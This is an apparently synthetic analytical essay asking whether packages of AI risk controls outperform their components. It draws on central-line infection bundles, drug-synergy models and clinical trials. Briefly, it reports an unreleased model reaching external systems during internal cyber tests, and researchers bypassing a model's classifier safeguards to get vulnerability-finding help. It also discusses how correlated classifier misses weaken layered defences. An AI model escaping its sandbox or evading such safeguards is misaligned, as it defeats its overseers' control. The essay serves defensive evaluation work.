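# Whether bundles of AI risk controls outperform their individual components

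## Care bundles in hospitals and control packages in AI

A care bundle is a small set of clinical practices, usually three to five, that hospital staff carry out together for every eligible patient. AI developers similarly apply several measures, or controls, to one model to keep people from misusing it or to keep the model itself from doing damage. A package is a set of controls that a developer deploys and judges as one, and each practice in a bundle or control in a package is a component. Hospitals and developers both expect the whole set to work better than any component would alone, but they tend to introduce all the components at once, which makes that expectation hard to check.

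Hospitals have used bundles since 2001, and one of the first two dealt with infections from central lines.

### Central lines and the counting of infections

A central line is a thin tube that a clinician threads through a blood vessel until its tip lies in or near the heart, or in one of the body's largest vessels. Staff use it to give drugs, fluids and nutrition, draw blood, and monitor pressures in the circulation. It also lets microbes get past the skin.

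The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts a case as a central line-associated bloodstream infection when a laboratory identifies an eligible organism in the blood, the organism does not come from an infection elsewhere in the body, and a central line that has been in for more than two days is still in place or was removed the day before. The infection is called "associated" because the definition requires this timing but not proof that the line was the cause. In *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026), the CDC put the US total at about 18,100 a year, after a 10% fall between 2023 and 2024.

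Hospitals measure central-line infections per 1,000 line-days, because a raw count would make a busy unit look worse than a quiet one. At the same hour each day, someone counts the patients who have at least one central line, counting each patient once regardless of how many lines they have. The sum of these daily counts is the number of line-days. A unit with 15 such patients on each of 30 days has 450 line-days, so one infection gives it a rate of 2.2 per 1,000. A second infection would double that rate, so a single unit's monthly rate is a poor guide to whether a bundle works.

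Taking out lines that patients no longer need prevents infections but also reduces line-days, so the infection rate per line-day can stay flat while fewer patients fall ill.

### The care bundle and its rules

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit, devised the bundle in a project with the Voluntary Hospital Association and intensive care teams from 13 hospitals. Resar, Griffin and colleagues (2012) recall in *Using Care Bundles to Improve Health Care Quality* that the teams began with broad reforms such as joint ward rounds and daily goals, but made little progress. The project then focused mainly on patients on ventilators and patients with central lines. Harm was common and expensive in these groups, and clinicians already agreed on much of what good care looked like.

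The design rules for bundles came out of that work. A bundle has three to five components, each with enough evidence behind it that the team does not spend the project debating what to include. The components should be relatively independent, so that staff who skip one can still do the others. A team that works in one place delivers the bundle to a defined group of patients. The approach worked less well when IHI tried it on surgical infections, where at least four teams often handled the same patient and rarely met.

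Compliance is the share of occasions on which staff carried out the bundle as specified, and it is scored all-or-none. A patient who received four components out of five counts as a failure, unless the record gives a medical reason for the omission. The target is 95% of patients. If lapses on different components are independent and staff deliver each of five components 90% of the time, only 59% of patients get all five. Under the same assumption, meeting the 95% target requires about 99% on every component. Most clinicians in the original project assumed they were already delivering the components reliably, but some units then measured their full compliance and found it was 10 to 20% at best.

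Care bundles are also kept short because each added component makes full compliance harder. *Barriers and facilitators to the successful development, implementation and evaluation* (Gilhooly, Green and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 99 studies of bundles in acute hospital care outside intensive care units. Compliance fell as the number of components rose, with rank correlations of −0.47 and −0.65 in two groups of studies. Some of that fall would occur even if staff were as careful as before, because each component is another chance to miss one. Compliance was also lower for complicated components than for simple ones, which the number of components does not explain.

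IHI defines a bundle as a set of practices that, done together, "will result in significantly better outcomes than when implemented individually". This builds an empirical claim, possibly only a hope, into the definition. Carol Haraden, a former IHI vice president, went further in IHI's *What Is a Bundle?*, arguing that if one of four components is removed, the results will not be the same. Resar and colleagues, however, attribute the success of bundles to measurement, with little role for how the components combine in the patient. Because only complete delivery counts, a team has to reorganise its work and cooperate, which makes care reliable. They even state that a bundle does not itself improve care. On this account, the gain comes from delivering practices reliably, and a hospital that delivered its single best practice every time might achieve a good part of it.

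### The five components of the central-line bundle

What the components could add to one another depends partly on how microbes get in. The chapter on pathogenesis in CDC's *Background Information* (2011) lists four routes. Most commonly in short-term lines, organisms on the skin move along the outside of the line to its tip. Hands, or contaminated fluids and devices, can also contaminate the line or its hub (the connector outside the body) directly. Less often, an infection elsewhere in the body reaches the line through the blood, and rarely, the infused fluid is itself contaminated.

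| Component | What staff do | Route it should block |
|---|---|---|
| Hand hygiene | Wash, or use an alcohol rub, before and after touching the site or the line | Organisms carried on hands to the tube or hub |
| Maximal barrier precautions | Wear cap, mask, sterile gown and gloves; cover the patient with a full-body sterile drape | Organisms from staff or uncovered skin reaching the tube during insertion |
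| Chlorhexidine skin antisepsis | Clean the insertion site with this antiseptic | Skin organisms moving along the tube |
| Choice of site | Avoid the femoral vein, in the groin, in adults | Skin organisms again, by avoiding a site prone to heavy colonisation |
| Daily review | Ask each day whether the patient needs the line, and remove it promptly if not | All four, by ending the exposure |

The evidence for the individual components is uneven. The chapter on prevention in CDC's *Background Information* (2011) cites a pooled analysis of 4,143 catheters in which chlorhexidine cut infections by 49% compared with povidone iodine, an older antiseptic. One randomised trial compared barriers with gloves and a small drape. It found about a third as much catheter contamination with barriers, and a drop in bloodstream infections that could have been due to chance (relative risk 0.16, confidence interval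 0.02 to 1.30). The infections in the barrier group came much later and involved gram-negative bacteria, whereas the staphylococci that live on skin are gram-positive, as one would expect if barriers had blocked infection through the skin but not by other routes. As of 2011, CDC knew of no single trial that had satisfactorily compared the three veins usually used.

Hand hygiene fits the central line bundle least well. *Appendix 2. Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections Fact Sheet*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reproduces expert grades for all five practices. Hand hygiene has the lowest, B-II, while barriers, chlorhexidine and site choice have A-I. Haraden's rule that every component must rest on randomised trials would be hard to apply to hand hygiene. Resar and colleagues themselves advise against including it in future bundles, because staff perform it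 at each contact rather than once per patient, which complicates the all-or-none count.

The measures in the table also overlap a good deal. Barriers, chlorhexidine and site choice all work against organisms on the skin. If one of them prevents most of the infections those organisms cause, the others may have few left to prevent.

### Controls around an AI model

The controls in an AI package act at different points in a model's life. Developers can first filter the text that a large language model learns from, for instance by removing laboratory methods for making pathogens more dangerous. They then use further training, called safety training, to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Once people are using the model, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

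Limits on access and tools determine who may use a model and what it can reach. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) across its research systems. An unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Monitoring after release involves searching usage records for patterns that no single request would reveal. Organisational rules, the last item on the list, apply at every stage and cover who approves a release, which tests come first and what follows an incident. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework of this kind to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code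 of practice for general-purpose AI. The technical controls on this list are also called safeguards.

Anthropic described one such package in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In June 2026, the company released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards combine training to decline dangerous requests, classifiers that monitor requests and outputs, and later analysis of misuse patterns. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a trick that barely gets past them is likely to unlock something harmless.

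The safeguards also cause false refusals, in which the model does not answer harmless requests. Interconnects, in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, quoted an early company figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback to the older model. Users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and later analysis needs these stored records. In Mythos 5, restricted access replaces part of the screening, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two different control packages. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.1 versions, which it presented in its *System Card* (2026) that September.

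The company calls this approach defence in depth. The reasoning is that no layer is perfect, but one may catch what another misses, so an attacker has to get past all of them. OpenAI similarly intended to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack", according to *OpenAI*, a brief notice for Bloomberg (Coulton, 2025). However, a second layer helps only with the cases that the first one misses, so it adds nothing against a trick that defeats both.

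This is nearly the opposite of IHI's picture. Haraden's bundle fails if any component is omitted. Defence in depth uses several layers because each will sometimes fail, and the package should still work when one does. The same set of components cannot fit both descriptions, and the overlap in the central-line bundle suggests that hospitals may have more defence in depth than the word "bundle" implies.

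### Where the comparison breaks down

Attackers study AI controls and look for weaknesses, whereas bacteria can evolve tolerance to an antiseptic but do not study a ward's routine to find the step that staff skip. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had got round its safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and flags more harmless coding requests than before. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. Last year's infection rate on a ward is still a fair guide to this year's, but the residual rate of an AI package, meaning the share of harmful cases that still get through, holds only for the attacks that someone has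 tried.

The components also work in different ways. Chlorhexidine reduces the number of organisms on the patient's skin, which makes any lapse in the barriers less dangerous. Many AI safeguards only allow or block requests and leave the model unchanged, although data filtering and safety training do alter it. Blocking is easier to study in one respect, because a developer can log which classifier stopped which request, whereas nobody can tell which component of a care bundle prevented an infection. A classifier also runs on every request without anyone having to remember it. If bundles succeed mainly by getting tired people to do five things reliably, as Resar and colleagues believe, then that benefit is of little use for automatic filters, though it may carry over to organisational rules.

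The two fields also differ in how much time and effort a test takes. Lavallée, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of care bundles on patient outcomes*, found 37 eligible studies, of which 31 were before-and-after comparisons with a control group and six were randomised trials. The median intervention lasted 31.5 months, and a hospital cannot rerun those months without one component, such as chlorhexidine. Anthropic, by contrast, needed about two weeks to investigate the Amazon report, try the one exploit in it on at least eight other models and build a new classifier. A developer with four safeguards that can be switched on and off can automatically run the same set of attacks against all 16 combinations. Filtered training data is harder to test this way, because leaving the filter out means training another model. Rerunning recorded attacks also doesn't account for attackers who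 would have changed tactics.

AI developers are in a better position than hospitals to find out what each component contributes, but their answers go out of date faster. In either field, the claim that a package "works" can mean that it beats having no package (or, in a hospital, usual care), that it beats its best single component, or that it beats what the separate effects of its components predict. Anyone paying for the other components would want to know whether the package beats the best one alone.

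## What it means for a package to outperform its parts

Suppose a ward has 10 central-line infections per 1,000 line-days when staff carry out neither of two practices, A and B. The rate is 6 with A alone, 5 with B alone, and 2 with both. These rates are invented, but a hospital or developer with four real rates would also have to choose which ones to compare.

### Three yardsticks

The easiest comparison is with no control at all. The package reduces the rate from 10 to 2, but this comparison cannot show whether B caused most of the reduction.

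B is the best single component, with a rate of 5. The package prevents three more infections per 1,000 line-days than B alone, which is the hospital's gain from adding A. Pharmacologists call this comparison with the best single component the highest single agent model. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) cites a 1989 review by Berenbaum for it.

A more demanding test compares the package with the result expected if A and B acted independently. A leaves 60% of infections and B leaves 50%. If B works equally well on the infections that A fails to prevent, the two together leave 30%, or 3 per 1,000 line-days. This is called Bliss independence, after Chester Bliss's 1939 paper on poisons applied jointly. Pharmacologists usually calculate the share prevented, y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂, which here is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7. The package's actual rate of 2 is below 3, so it shows synergy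 by this standard.

Other results for the same package would pass some of these comparisons and fail others:

| Rate with both A and B | Better than no control (10)? | Better than B alone (5)? | Better than independence predicts (3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tang and colleagues point out that the Bliss prediction is never worse than the better component alone. A package that beats the prediction therefore also beats its best component, but a package can beat its best component without beating the prediction. At a rate of 4, the package would be worth having, even though the usual term for that result would be "Bliss antagonism". Tang and colleagues find that label misleading and prefer "non-interaction" for results in this middle range.

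A package can have synergy and still perform poorly. *Drug independence and the curability of cancer by combination chemotherapy* (Pomeroy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) compares two pairs of drugs. In the weaker pair, each drug kills half of the cancer cells, so if they act independently, both together should kill 75%. If they kill 90% instead, the pair is synergistic, but 10% of the cells survive. In the stronger pair, each drug kills 99%, and the two together leave 0.01% alive without any synergy. Even one of the stronger drugs alone leaves only 1%, a tenth of what survives the synergistic pair.

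### Ratios and differences

The Bliss prediction multiplies the shares of infections that remain, so it works on the ratio scale. Another method is to add the infections prevented, which works on the difference scale. A prevents 4 per 1,000 line-days and B prevents 5, for a total of 9, but the package prevents only 8. The package is therefore less than additive on the difference scale, although the four rates are the same.

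A seems to make B stronger when B's effect is measured as a percentage reduction, but weaker when it is measured as the number of infections prevented. B alone halves the rate, from 10 to 5 infections per 1,000 line-days, while adding B to A cuts it by two-thirds, from 6 to 2. That is 5 infections prevented per 1,000 line-days when B is used alone and 4 when it is added to A.

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the standard formulas. The rate is p₀₀ with neither component, p₁₀ or p₀₁ with only one, and p₁₁ with both.

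- Difference scale: p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 2 − 6 − 5 + 10 = 1, where 0 would mean no interaction.
- Ratio scale: (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁) = 20/30 ≈ 0.67, where 1 would mean no interaction.

Because the rates measure harm, the positive value on the difference scale is a shortfall, and the value below 1 on the ratio scale is a bonus. The two scales would disagree in the same way for any package rate between 1 and 3 in this example. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if both components affect the outcome, they always interact on at least one of the two scales. A claim that two controls "do not interact" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

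Neither scale suits every purpose. Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, note that guidelines suggest reporting both, but they consider differences more relevant to prevention because they help decide where to send treatments. A hospital that can afford to introduce B on one more ward would prevent more infections by choosing a ward without A. However, adding differences predicts the combined effect poorly when the components are strong. If A alone prevented 6 of 10 infections and B alone prevented 7, the predicted total would be 13, which is more than the 10 that could be prevented.

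Pharmacologists argued over reference models for decades. In 1992, participants at a conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed only that researchers should name the model they used, by writing "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy". Loewe additivity assumes that a drug combined with itself should act like a larger dose of the same drug. It requires a dose-response curve for each component, so it can't be applied to a component without one, such as a sterile gown. Tang and colleagues report that researchers still tend to favour whichever model predicts a smaller combined effect, since that makes synergy easier to find. A developer who calls a package synergistic without naming a model can also choose whichever one best supports the claim.

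Establishing synergy also takes far more data than establishing that a package beats its best component. Suppose the ward's four rates each came from 10,000 line-days, with 100, 60, 50 and 20 infections, and that infections are independent events. The package's rate would be 40% of B's, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 67%, so the package would clearly beat B. But the interval around the ratio-scale interaction of 0.67 would run from about 0.36 to 1.23, so it would still be unclear whether there is any synergy.

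Nova and colleagues ran into this problem in data from seven randomised trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs, with 27,020 participants in total. Separately, the two treatments reduced the risk of major cardiovascular events by about 7% and 20%. Together they reduced it by 36%, nine points more than the sum, but the interval around that difference ran from −12 to 34 points.

### Components that only admit or block

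A classifier that screens requests either lets a request through or stops it, which allows a more exact account than the ward example does. Suppose that one classifier misses a share p₁ of harmful requests, that another misses a share p₂, and that either can block a request by itself. A harmful request then gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the identity for the share that does:

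joint residual = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ is the correlation between the two classifiers' misses. It is zero when a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and positive when they tend to miss the same requests. When φ is zero, the expression reduces to p₁p₂, the Bliss prediction.

Let the first classifier miss 40 of 100 harmful requests and the second miss 50:

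| Correlation of misses (φ) | Requests that pass both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.4 | about 30 |
| about 0.82 (the largest possible) | 40 |

φ cannot reach 1 here because the second classifier misses more requests than the first. At its maximum, everything that gets past the first classifier also gets past the second, so the package does no better than the first alone.

The two classifiers together cannot do worse than the first alone, because any request that gets past both is one of the 40 that get past the first. The same holds for any number of components, provided that they only admit or block requests and that the requests stay fixed. Under those conditions, a package always stops at least as much harm as its best component, and it stops more if another component catches something the best one misses.

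In the ward example, suppose each practice prevents a fixed set of infections. A prevents 4, B prevents 5 and the two together prevent 8, so the sets share one infection, compared with the two expected by chance (a φ of about −0.41). The "synergy" on the ratio scale would then reflect coverage, because B prevents more than its share of the infections that A misses. The shared infection also accounts for the whole shortfall on the difference scale, and it could be credited to either practice.

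However, the same four rates would fit a ward where A makes B work better, as chlorhexidine may do for the barriers. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism. Only a rate below 1 would rule out the fixed sets, which can prevent at most 4 + 5 = 9 infections. More generally, according to Nova and colleagues, if the joint reduction exceeds the sum of the separate reductions, the combination must protect some people whom neither component would protect alone, provided that the comparison is free of confounding and neither component harms anyone.

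A given correlation also raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the components are good. Pomeroy and colleagues calculate this for cancer cells that resist two drugs. If one cell in 1,000 resists each drug and the two kinds of resistance are uncorrelated, one in a million resists both. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The identity gives the same result for two safeguards that each miss one harmful request in 1,000. Multiplying their separate miss rates would therefore be very misleading unless someone had measured φ and found it extremely close to zero.

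### False alarms and interference

False refusals combine in the opposite way, because any one component can cause them. If two classifiers each block 5% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, the package blocks 9.75%. If they block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 5%. Overlap therefore reduces false refusals, though it also weakens the package against harmful requests.

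A package may refuse more harmless requests than its best single component, such as a classifier, which complicates comparing the two. Making the classifier stricter, until it refused as many harmless requests as the package does, would also stop more harmful ones. A package that beats the classifier at its usual setting might still lose to the stricter version.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals for a stack of seven safeguards around a small open model. From the components' separate results, they estimated that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. They had set four of the seven to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, so neither figure predicts the refusal rate in everyday use. The gap between them is more relevant here. Part of it may be explained by two safeguards that did more than admit or block. One added a system prompt that primed the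 model to refuse, and the other queried the model with slightly altered copies of each prompt and took a vote.

A package is not guaranteed to do at least as well as its best component when the components interfere with one another. Interference can arise when one component changes another's input, the system they both protect, or how people behave. For example, a safeguard that rewrites a request may remove the wording that the next classifier would have caught. In a hospital, staff who trust the antiseptic might take less care with the drape.

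Drugs can also weaken each other. Schlachter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens*, reanalysed five large trials in advanced urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder. They predicted how long each combination would hold the disease back by adding the times its parts achieved separately. Immunotherapy with cisplatin-based chemotherapy matched the prediction, but immunotherapy with carboplatin, another platinum drug, fell well short. They conclude that carboplatin blunts the immunotherapy. However, doctors chose which platinum drug each patient received, so differences between patients may have contributed to the shortfall. A combination that falls short of the sum can also still outperform its best drug alone.

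### Different components for different cases

A package can outperform its best component even if no component helps another. In cancer treatment, for example, tumours of the same type respond very differently to the same drug, so a patient who takes two drugs has two chances that one will work. Each patient benefits only from the drug that works better on their tumour. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, call this independent action.

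They tested the idea on a melanoma trial of two immunotherapy drugs, ipilimumab and nivolumab. Tumours shrank by at least 30% in 24% of patients on ipilimumab and 54% on nivolumab. The median time before the disease progressed was about 3 months on ipilimumab, 7 on nivolumab and more than 12 on the two together. Since 12 is more than 3 plus 7, this looks like synergy.

Palmer and Sorger then simulated patients who could benefit from at most one of the two drugs. For each patient, they drew a response to ipilimumab and a response to nivolumab from the trial's own results and kept only the better one. With uncorrelated responses, the median was about 14 months, and a weak correlation of 0.25 fitted the trial best. Medians can mislead here because some patients do well for a long time and others hardly benefit at all. The second drug only has to help enough of the poor responders for the median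 patient to be one who does well.

In mice, researchers can study this more directly by transplanting one patient's tumour into several animals and trying a different drug in each. Of 41 stomach tumours, 11 (27%) went at least three months without progressing on a drug called alpelisib, and 7 (17%) did on an experimental drug, LLM871. Only one tumour did well on both, so if every tumour had received the better of the two drugs, the total would have been 17 (41%). The pair would then beat either drug across all the tumours, without doing better on any single tumour than the better drug for that tumour. A stack of classifiers can likewise block more than any one of its members does, even if each thing it blocks would have been blocked by some member alone.

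In about a third of the combinations that Palmer and Sorger examined, patients did better than independent action predicts. For instance, adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy for ovarian and colorectal cancer delayed progression by about two months more than expected. The predictions depend on how strongly the responses to two drugs are correlated. Nobody can measure this directly in patients, so Palmer and Sorger mostly took a range from the mouse data. If the true correlations are much higher than that range, independent action accounts for less of the benefit.

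Later work used a higher prediction, in which each patient gets the benefit of the better drug plus some benefit from the weaker one. *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer* (2023) applied it to combinations that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1995 and 2020, and 95% did no better than predicted. Schlachter and colleagues likewise found no synergy in any of their five combinations. At least in cancer, combinations seldom need synergy to help patients.

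A combination can beat its best component even when the components weaken each other. In Palmer and Sorger's simulations, two drugs with unrelated responses still beat one drug when combining them meant cutting both doses to two-thirds, which is equivalent to the drugs weakening each other. Giving each patient their better drug at full dose might have worked even better, if doctors could tell in advance which one it was.

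The gain from combining components is greatest when they are about equally strong and their successes are only weakly correlated. In the mouse data, the average correlation was 0.51 for drugs with related targets, compared with 0.28 between targeted drugs and conventional chemotherapy. Successes may also be more correlated among the central-line practices that all target skin organisms.

Even so, Palmer and Sorger expected fewer than 5% of all possible pairs of individually active drugs in the mouse data to improve on the best single drug for a given type of tumour. Most of those pairs did not include the best drug. A package of AI risk controls may likewise outperform each of its components and still do worse than a control its designers left out.

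## Whether central-line bundles reduce infections

Most studies of the central-line bundle compare it with usual care, the easiest of the three comparisons to pass. In many units, usual care already included washing hands, draping patients and cleaning skin with chlorhexidine. A bundle could add more in units where staff were doing less of this.

### The Keystone project in Michigan

The best-known result comes from Keystone, an intensive care safety project that began in Michigan in October 2003. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed 103 intensive care units for up to 18 months after each introduced the five practices. Units chose their own starting dates, and there was no control group.

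The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 line-days at the start to 2.3 in the first three months after the change, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Adjusted for hospital size and teaching status, the final rate was an estimated 34% of the original (interval 23% to 50%), which is the 66% reduction that later papers quote. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower rates lasted another 18 months.

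The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 line-days to zero, but this does not mean that half the units had eliminated infections. A typical unit had about 450 line-days in three months, so even with a true rate of 1.4 per 1,000, it would have no infections in roughly half of its quarters.

The hospitals introduced much more than the five practices. Each unit named a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and they joined conference calls every other week and statewide meetings twice a year. Staff kept the supplies for inserting a line on one cart and went through a checklist. If someone skipped a step, a colleague was to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. Teams received their infection counts every month and rates every quarter. The units also adopted a daily goals sheet, a programme to improve safety culture and a separate set of measures against pneumonia in patients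 on ventilators.

Pronovost and colleagues could not separate the effects of these measures. They lacked the money to observe line insertions, so nobody knows how often staff followed the five practices before or after the change. They also did not record which organisms caused the infections, which might have shown whether fewer infections were coming from the skin.

At the launch, 13 of the 67 hospitals (19%) included chlorhexidine in the central-line kits for their intensive care units. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 43 hospitals (64%) stocked it in their central-line carts. At least one component of the bundle was therefore new to many of these units. But total line-days hardly changed, so earlier removal of lines probably contributed little.

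The starting rate came from only 55 of the 103 units, mainly because 40 others introduced the practices immediately. The missing baseline data do not seem to explain the result, since the rate fell even more, by 85%, in the 53 units that reported continuously from the start. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Pronovost and colleagues argued that infections had not fallen so steeply outside Michigan, but they had no data from the state's non-participating units.

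### Matching Michigan and the background trend

Between 2009 and 2011, England ran a national programme called Matching Michigan to try to reproduce the result. All 139 acute hospitals with intensive care units agreed to take part, and 215 of their 223 units sent in data. The units joined in four successive groups, and staff received training in the practices some months after their unit began counting infections.

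Over 20 months, the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 line-days, a 60% reduction that would count as success by the standard applied to Keystone. Because groups of units started at different times, those already trained could be compared with those still waiting, which had not been possible in Michigan. Each new group began with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after its training. Rates had evidently been falling in the waiting units too, and they fell no faster after staff were trained. Infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care also declined in parallel, although the programme did not address them.

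English hospitals had been under pressure for several years to reduce infections. The health department had published guidance on central lines in 2007, and bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant staphylococcus, had halved since 2008. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study based on observation in the wards, found that staff knew the bundle and used it widely in every unit the researchers observed, including two that had not joined the programme. In 11 of the 17 participating units, the main or only response to the programme was to set up a system for counting infections.

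Some of the decline may also reflect how units counted infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that detection, diagnosis and reporting varied substantially between units. In the 17 units the programme checked, the number of blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days, and a unit that takes fewer cultures will find fewer infections.

Matching Michigan is therefore weak evidence against the bundle, because the units waiting to join the programme were already using much of the bundle. It is stronger evidence against the before-and-after method. A researcher with only the overall rates from England would have credited the programme with a 60% reduction, most or all of which may have happened without it.

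### Pooled results from different study designs

Marang-van de Mheen and van Bodegom-Vos (2016), in *Meta-analysis of the central line bundle for preventing catheter-related infections*, pooled 59 studies of the same five practices. The risk of infection was 56% lower with the bundle (relative risk 0.44, interval 0.39 to 0.50). Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. Only six had a low risk on at least four of the five points the reviewers checked and no high risk on any. In those six, the reduction was 52% (interval 32% to 66%), and the results were consistent with one another. If poor methods explained the whole effect, the reduction in these better studies should have been smaller than 52%.

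The reviewers still rated the strength of the evidence as low overall and moderate for the six better studies. They used GRADE, a standard framework for judging how likely further research is to change an estimate. They suspected that GRADE partly explained the ratings, since it puts studies with a control group, or with regular measurements before and after a change, on the same level as much weaker observational work. But they were also cautious because the two best studies had reached opposite conclusions about the bundle, infection rates were falling anyway, and hospitals had used different methods to get staff to comply.

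*Prevention of Catheter-Related Infections and Complications* cites a separate meta-analysis that also found a figure of 0.44. Real differences between the studies in that meta-analysis accounted for 89% of the variation in their results, and chance for the rest. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement adds little evidence. With so much variation, the average of 0.44 is also a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

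Reviews of bundles in general are less favourable. Lavallée and colleagues found a relative risk of 0.66 (interval 0.59 to 0.75) for bad outcomes in controlled before-and-after studies with 119,178 participants. In the randomised trials, which had 2,049 participants, the relative risk was 0.97 (0.71 to 1.34). They considered all of this evidence very low certainty.

None of the six randomised trials tested a central-line bundle, so they don't show that bundles work only in studies without randomisation. They dealt with lung disease, surgical infections, contaminated intravenous tubing, mouth care, stroke and pressure ulcers, and the stroke trial reported no patient outcomes. The pooled result was probably influenced most by the surgical trial, which ended early with more infections in the bundle group. Comparing the randomised and non-randomised studies therefore partly means comparing different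 conditions. Lavallée and colleagues also judged four of the six randomised trials to be at high risk of bias.

Even so, before-and-after studies are likely to exaggerate the benefit of bundles. If infections are falling by 20% a year anyway, a comparison of two periods two years apart will show a 36% reduction for a bundle that does nothing. A control group corrects for this only if its infection rate falls as fast as the rate in the bundle units would have fallen without the bundle, and the units that volunteer may be the ones already improving. Hospitals also tend to act after a bad spell, and because a single unit has so few infections, its next few months will usually look better whatever it does. Staff who know they are being watched may also take more care with everything (the Hawthorne effect).

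Randomisation deals with most of these problems, but by the time a practice has enough support to justify a large trial, many control hospitals are usually already following it.

### The REDUCCTION trial in Australia

Both difficulties appear in REDUCCTION, a randomised trial in 37 Australian renal services from December 2016 to March 2020. *Multifaceted intervention to reduce haemodialysis catheter related bloodstream infections* (Kotwal, Cass and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. All the services began without the bundle, and each was randomly assigned one of three dates to adopt it. Between the first and last dates, the researchers could compare services that had adopted the bundle with services that were still waiting.

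Services recorded 158 confirmed infections in 497,875 catheter-days before they switched to the bundle and 157 in 648,390 catheter-days afterwards. The raw rate fell by about 24%, from 0.32 to 0.24 per 1,000 catheter-days, and a before-and-after study would have attributed that fall to the bundle. But the days with the bundle came later on average, and the rate had already changed during the opening phase, when no service had the bundle. After Kotwal and colleagues adjusted for the time period and for differences between services, the estimated rate was 0.21 without the bundle and 0.29 with it, a ratio of 1.37 (interval 0.85 to 2.21).

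That interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that the bundle caused infections. The researchers had planned for a starting rate of 2.5 per 1,000 and, with Keystone in mind, expected the bundle to halve it. The actual rate was about an eighth of what they expected, which made the estimate much less precise. Even so, if the model is right, the interval excludes any reduction of more than 15%.

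The other outcomes are a little more encouraging. Suspected or possible bloodstream infections had a ratio of 0.52 (interval 0.26 to 1.03), and all catheter-related infections, including those at the skin, had a ratio of 0.72 (0.52 to 1.01). For confirmed, suspected and possible bloodstream infections together, the ratio was 0.99. Staff may have become better at confirming infections they would earlier have recorded as suspected, which would make the main result look worse than it was.

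Many of the services had little left to change because a national guideline had covered much of the bundle since 2013. Only nine of the 37 services had to introduce antimicrobial dressings, and three added antimicrobial solutions for filling the catheter between dialysis sessions. The others already had access to one or the other. The bundle was also longer than Michigan's five practices, with instructions on insertion, maintenance, removal and patient education. Dialysis catheters stay in much longer than most lines in intensive care, so hygiene on the day of insertion may matter less for them.

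The trial also provided some of the support that had accompanied the practices in Michigan during both phases. Every service had to name clinical leaders and enter its infections in a shared national database from the first day, before it received the bundle. If leadership and measurement account for much of a bundle's success, REDUCCTION's baseline would already have included that benefit. The early fall in the raw rate is consistent with this explanation, but also with a general decline in infections.

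A low starting rate also limits how many infections a bundle can prevent. In an average Michigan unit, the fall from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days meant about one fewer infection every 160 catheter-days. Halving a rate of 0.3 would prevent about one every 6,700. A hospital might reasonably decide that this smaller benefit did not justify the extra dressings, which several of the Australian services had trouble affording.

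### Recent studies of central-line bundles

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly show the same pattern, with large effects where infections were common and uncertain ones where the practices were already routine. In *P-1149. Reducing Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections (CLABSI) Using Bundled Care Strategies*, James and Raju (2026) report that infections in a 12-bed unit in rural South India fell from 8.9 to 5.1 per 1,000 line-days after staff adopted the five practices. The study had no control group and only six months of baseline data.

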